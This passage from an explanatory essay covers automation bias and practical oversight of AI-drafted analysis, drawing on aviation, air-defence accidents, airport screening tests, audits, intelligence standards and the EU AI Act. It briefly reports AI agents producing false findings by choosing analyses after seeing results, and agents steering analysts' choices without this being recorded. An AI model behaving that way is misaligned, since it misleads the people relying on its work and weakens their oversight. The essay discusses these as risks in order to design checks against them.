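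Before she opens the draft, the analyst can write down her own answer and how confident she is in it, in a single line such as "late, 60%". Without the percentage, she may later defend "late" as if she had been certain, and the quiz teams kept a wrong answer far more often when they were confident in it.

### Checking against a source the machine did not use

Pilots compare instruments that take their readings from different sources, so that one blocked tube or broken sensor does not make every reading wrong. The redesigned MCAS on the 737 MAX compares two sensors for the same reason.

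The benefit of checking a claim against a second source depends on how often that source would agree with a wrong claim. Suppose 5% of a machine's claims are wrong. In Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment, people who opened one of the chatbot's links accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones. At those rates, 3.9% of the claims that passed the check would still be wrong. Now suppose the analyst instead uses shipping records the machine never saw, which match 95% of right claims and 10% of wrong ones. Only about 0.6% of the claims that passed would be wrong. The rates for the shipping records are invented, and Kim and colleagues chose unusually hard questions, but the difference shows why a link supplied by the machine is a weaker check than a separate record.

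A second language model may not be a separate source if both models' answers draw on the same press release. The call screeners in Allegheny County, who noticed many faulty scores, could consult the original records.

To catch omissions, an analyst can read the contract before the machine's draft, list the five or six facts that any assessment should mention, and then look for them in the draft. This takes more work than checking the sentences already in the draft. Some claims will have no second source, and the report should mark them as unverified.

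### Deciding in advance what the machine may decide

Aviation settled in advance that a collision warning takes precedence over a controller's instructions. Armed forces make similar decisions about air-defence systems, which find aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis. Both offer much the same choice of how much to automate. The last column of the table adds a rough equivalent for written analysis.

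| Division of work | Aegis | Patriot | In written analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each object on the radar | Manual identification | Manual identification | The machine retrieves records and the analyst interprets them |
| The machine identifies objects | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification | The machine sorts and labels the evidence |
| The machine picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement | The machine drafts findings and the analyst approves each one |
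| The machine fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement | The machine sends out routine reports unless the analyst stops it |

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, because a ballistic missile leaves operators very little time to respond. Critics said the training relied on rote drills. The system's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also given operators confidence in it.

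During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery he mistook for an enemy missile system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and technical failures, including displays, software and an operating philosophy that did not suit the mission. That philosophy suited a war with many enemy missiles, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over Iraq. A rate of one fatal mistake per 20,000 sorties would produce about two fatal mistakes over that many flights.

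In some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the target. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff "is de facto a fully automated system". An office that requires an analyst to approve every finding could end up in the same position if she approves them without checking.

The Navy relied more on people. Several trained sailors help identify each object, even when Aegis can do so automatically, and a Navy training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might not be working. Yet in 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The ship was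 fighting Iranian boats at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship the year before.

The crew therefore failed to use correct output, which is underreliance, though they may have misread the display rather than distrusted it. Putting people in charge did not prevent the disaster. The comparison also cannot show which policy is safer, because it rests on a few accidents in different wars, with no count of correct decisions under either policy, and the Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* incident.

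The manual does illustrate a gap that an analyst's rules should close. If an aircraft did not identify itself and time was short, sailors had to assume that it was an enemy. A rule about who decides is incomplete without a default for the cases that nobody can settle in time. A purchasing office might adopt these rules:

- The agent may retrieve, sort and translate documents without approval.
- Where the draft and the original record differ on a figure or date, the record prevails.
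- Where the analyst and the agent calculate different results, neither goes into the report until someone has explained the difference.
- The analyst chooses the method and writes down why before the agent runs anything.
- A claim that nobody can check before the deadline stays out of the report or carries a label.

Some direct evidence supports the fourth rule, which is to plan the analysis in advance. In simulations by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents produced false findings by choosing the analysis after seeing the results. But a plan can turn out to be wrong for the data, so the analyst needs to be able to change it, provided she reports the change.

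### A second person with a job to do

On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors the instruments and speaks up about mistakes. Simply adding a second person achieved little in Skitka's experiments, where two students sharing an automated aid made about as many errors as one. A formal monitoring role can also fail. On Air France flight 447, the monitoring pilot asked his colleague to descend, but the nose stayed too high.

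A second reviewer adds less when both reviewers tend to overlook the same errors. If each finds 70% of errors and their misses are independent, together they find 91%. If the second finds only 30% of what the first missed, because the same explanation persuaded them both, the total is 79%.

In the analyst's version, the second person gets the question, the data and the list of claims, but not the machine's arguments or the first analyst's opinion. She should also be able to delay the report until someone has answered her objections in writing. No experiment described here has tested this arrangement on analysts. It can nearly double the work of a review, so it makes most sense for the few claims that would change the conclusion.

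An analyst can also use two separate reviews to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The second reviewer found eight of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If she found two-thirds of all the errors, there were 15 in total. The two lists contain 14 different errors, so about one remains. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of errors, such as facts left out of the report.

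### Planted errors

Airport screeners have the same difficulty as someone reviewing reports from a nearly faultless machine. Real weapons are so rare that screeners get little practice or feedback in finding them. Security authorities therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was false. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the FAA, which was then responsible for American airport security, was about to introduce the system. Many airports worldwide now use it.

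Airports plant these images to make targets more common, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect, and to measure how many of them a screener finds. In laboratory searches by Wolfe and colleagues, short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. People who report more readily also raise more false alarms, so an airport has to expect more unnecessary bag searches.

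Planted errors can measure a reviewer in the same way. Suppose a colleague adds 20 errors to a copy of a report. The reviewer finds 14 of them, or 70%, along with seven real errors. If she also found 70% of the real errors, their total was

7 / 0.70 = 10,

so about three remain.

This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 planted errors. The reviewer's true detection rate could be from about 46% to 88% (a 95% confidence interval), which puts the total between about eight and 15. The full range is wider because chance also affects how many of the real errors she found.

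The calculation also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier, and she finds only half of the real errors, there were 14 real errors and seven remain. To address this problem in airport screening, Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, proposed comparing how well screeners detected real and fictional threats.

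Different kinds of error need separate estimates because a reviewer may catch one kind more often than another. Suppose ten of the planted errors were wrong dates, of which the reviewer found nine, and ten were faulty causal explanations, of which she found five. If two of her seven real finds were dates and five were explanations, the estimated totals are 2 / 0.9 = 2.2 wrong dates and 5 / 0.5 = 10 faulty explanations. That leaves about five real errors still unfound, nearly all of them explanations, compared with three if the two kinds are pooled.

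Ranking individual reviewers requires far more data. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results over time and using a large library of threats that represent what screeners have to find. To measure a 70% detection rate to within five percentage points, an office would need about 320 planted errors per reviewer.

An office can make its planted errors realistic by copying mistakes the machine has made before. It should plant them only in a copy of the report and keep a list of them, because otherwise the six errors the reviewer missed would end up in the published version. The reviewer should know that such tests take place, but not when. The main drawback is the time the test takes her, which is 70 minutes at five minutes for each planted error she finds and writes up.

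Analysts still need breaks, even when errors are planted in the reports they check. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* points out that researchers know little about how performance changes during a session. Nobody has established a comparable limit for reading reports.

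### Random audits

A random audit measures the accuracy of the finished report rather than the reviewer's ability to catch planted errors. Someone picks claims at random and checks each one thoroughly against its source. The selection has to be random because an analyst who checks only the claims that look doubtful learns nothing about the rest.

Suppose an analyst checks 60 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. Some of the unchecked claims could still be wrong. If a share p of all claims is wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones is (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, so she can rule out error rates above about 5% with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of claims checked gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

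| Claims checked | Errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

If an auditor checks 60 randomly chosen claims from a 400-claim report and finds no errors, the report could still contain almost 20, because the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 4.9%. If she notices only 80% of the errors in the claims she checks, the limit rises to 6.1%.

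An audit that finds no errors can also miss a weak part of the report. In an earlier example, 0.5% of the figures in the supplier assessments were wrong, as were 8% of the causal explanations. At those rates, if 48 of the 60 sampled claims are figures and 12 are explanations, there is a 29% chance of finding no errors. An office that cares about explanations should sample them separately and check every claim that the conclusion depends on.

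Audits take a lot of time because most checks find no errors. At ten minutes per claim, checking 60 claims takes ten hours and checking 300 takes 50. An office can spread a 60-claim audit over 12 weeks by checking five claims a week, but if it switches to a new model halfway through, the results will mix the two models together.

### Working without the tool and keeping a log

Pilots maintain their skills by flying by hand and practising in simulators. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that the thinking involved in flying needs more practice than handling the controls. For an analyst, the equivalent is choosing the method and interpreting the results herself, which matters more than typing the code.

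An analyst might do one analysis in 20 without the agent to keep up her skills. If that analysis took 25 minutes longer, as the farm experiment suggests, the extra time would average little more than a minute per analysis. Additional errors may be a bigger problem, so a colleague could rerun the analysis with the agent before anyone uses the results. Comparing the two versions would also show whether the analyst can still do the work and what the agent adds. Nobody has measured how quickly analysts lose their skills, so the case for this practice rests on evidence about aircraft pilots and on the uncertain colonoscopy study.

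An analyst can model a log on the flight recorder, which lets investigators reconstruct a flight without relying on anyone's memory. This works only if the recorder stores the right data, and flight 447's recorder left out the flight director's commands. Records of AI-assisted analysis can have a similar gap. The records of the farm analysts' work attributed choices to them that the agent had argued for, and few of the analysts mentioned the agent's influence.

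A useful log therefore has one line for each important decision, with the analyst's first view, the machine's suggestion, the final choice, any evidence that changed her mind, and the model's name and version. This takes perhaps two minutes per decision if she writes it at the time. A log is needed because analysts' accounts are incomplete, but no study described here has tested whether keeping one improves decisions. Staff may also fill it in carelessly, or hide their use of the machine if managers use the log to catch them out.

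### Reporting mistakes without blame

Aviation deals with the fear of punishment through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. It grew out of the 1974 crash near Washington that also led regulators to require ground-proximity warnings. Six weeks before that crash, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew who later died.

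Pilots, controllers and others can report an incident to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the report. The FAA pays for the system but does not run it, so people do not have to report themselves to the agency that could punish them. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

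The reports reveal kinds of mistakes nobody had thought to look for, but they cannot show how common those mistakes are. A rise from 20 reports to 40 may mean mistakes doubled or people became more willing to report them. The system's effect on safety is also difficult to separate from everything else that made flying safer after 1976.

An analyst's version could be a shared file of near misses, such as a wrong delivery date caught an hour before the report went out. Each entry would leave out names and describe the machine's output, how the error got past the first check and how someone noticed it. A small office cannot offer real anonymity, since everyone will know who handled the account. A manager's promise not to punish honest mistakes therefore matters more there. Someone also has to read the file and change the procedures, or people will stop reporting.

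### What intelligence standards require

American intelligence agencies have had standards for written analysis since 2007. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets out nine standards. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, the director approved them again in June 2023. The standards do not mention AI, but several address problems that also occur in AI-written drafts.

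Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgements, and assess plausible alternative explanations. They must also explain when a judgement differs from an earlier one. These rules would expose some of what the farm analysts' reports left out, especially the case for the other method. However, an analyst would need to label a machine's summary of a document as a separate category, because it is neither the original evidence nor the analyst's own judgement.

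The directive also defines words for probability. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts must not combine a probability with a confidence level in the same sentence, because probability concerns the event and confidence concerns the strength of the evidence. If an office has its language model use the same scale, it can check the model's calibration. If only 65 of 100 predictions that the model called "very likely" come true, readers should discount the phrase when the model uses it.

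ODNI backs the standards with annual training, regular reviews of finished reports and an independent ombuds, an official to whom analysts can complain in confidence about bias or political pressure. Confidentiality does not cover serious misconduct. These measures don't show that the standards make analysis more accurate, and the standards can distract from the purpose of analysis. One criticism, made in a commentary in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, is that usefulness to decision-makers appears only as the fifth of nine standards, on the sixth page of eight.

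A newer directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes staff responsible for analysis that uses AI and requires that they be able to challenge, reject or replace the AI's findings. Agencies must audit their systems, provide a way to report misuse and, unless secrecy prevents it, tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Federal News Network reported that a separate standard from December 2024 covers how analysts cite open-source and commercial information, including AI-powered services.

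The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes CIA analysts experimenting with ways to validate and cite AI-assisted findings. It also lists two open questions, how much confidence such findings deserve and how to separate them from human judgement.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied how to communicate the uncertainty in "AI-enriched intelligence" to senior officials. Its 2024 report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, recommended giving them a short, plain account of the AI's role and limits, with technical detail available to those who want it. It also recommended training for analysts and decision-makers and a formal accreditation scheme for the AI systems. A purchasing manager could use the same layered format, with one sentence at the top of an assessment on what the machine did and a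 link to the log.

### Article 14 and its critics

The European Union has written automation bias into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as many of those used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. The text, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives it, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

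- understand the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output;
- remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much;
- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

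*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary supplier assessment would probably fall outside the high-risk category, so most analysts would be following Article 14 by choice.

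Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law gives this duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that should have it. Article 14 addresses the provider, who controls the design and the instructions, but the organisation using the system controls workload, training and deadlines, which also affect overreliance. A separate article requires that organisation to choose competent, trained overseers but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read the two articles together and make both parties responsible.

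They also doubt that anyone could enforce the duty. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision does not prove that the overseer was biased. There is often no agreed right answer either. Suppose a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails a provider's test with an 80% minimum. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law rather than the test.

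Ben Green raised a more basic objection in a 2022 paper on 41 policies for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies require, and warned that the policies can then make a flawed algorithm look safe. He proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, also criticises the belief that a human reviewer makes other worries about AI unnecessary.

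Much of the evidence supports this objection, including the disappointing results of warnings and training. But the Allegheny County call screeners' success suggests that people can oversee a machine under some conditions. An office can test whether its own staff can do so.

Planted errors would provide such a test, because their right answers are known and a few hundred of them would show a pattern that no single decision can. The test should also count how many correct outputs the overseers reject. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a provider who fears a penalty for automation bias has a reason to design a system that makes people too sceptical, while the extra mistakes would harm the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about.
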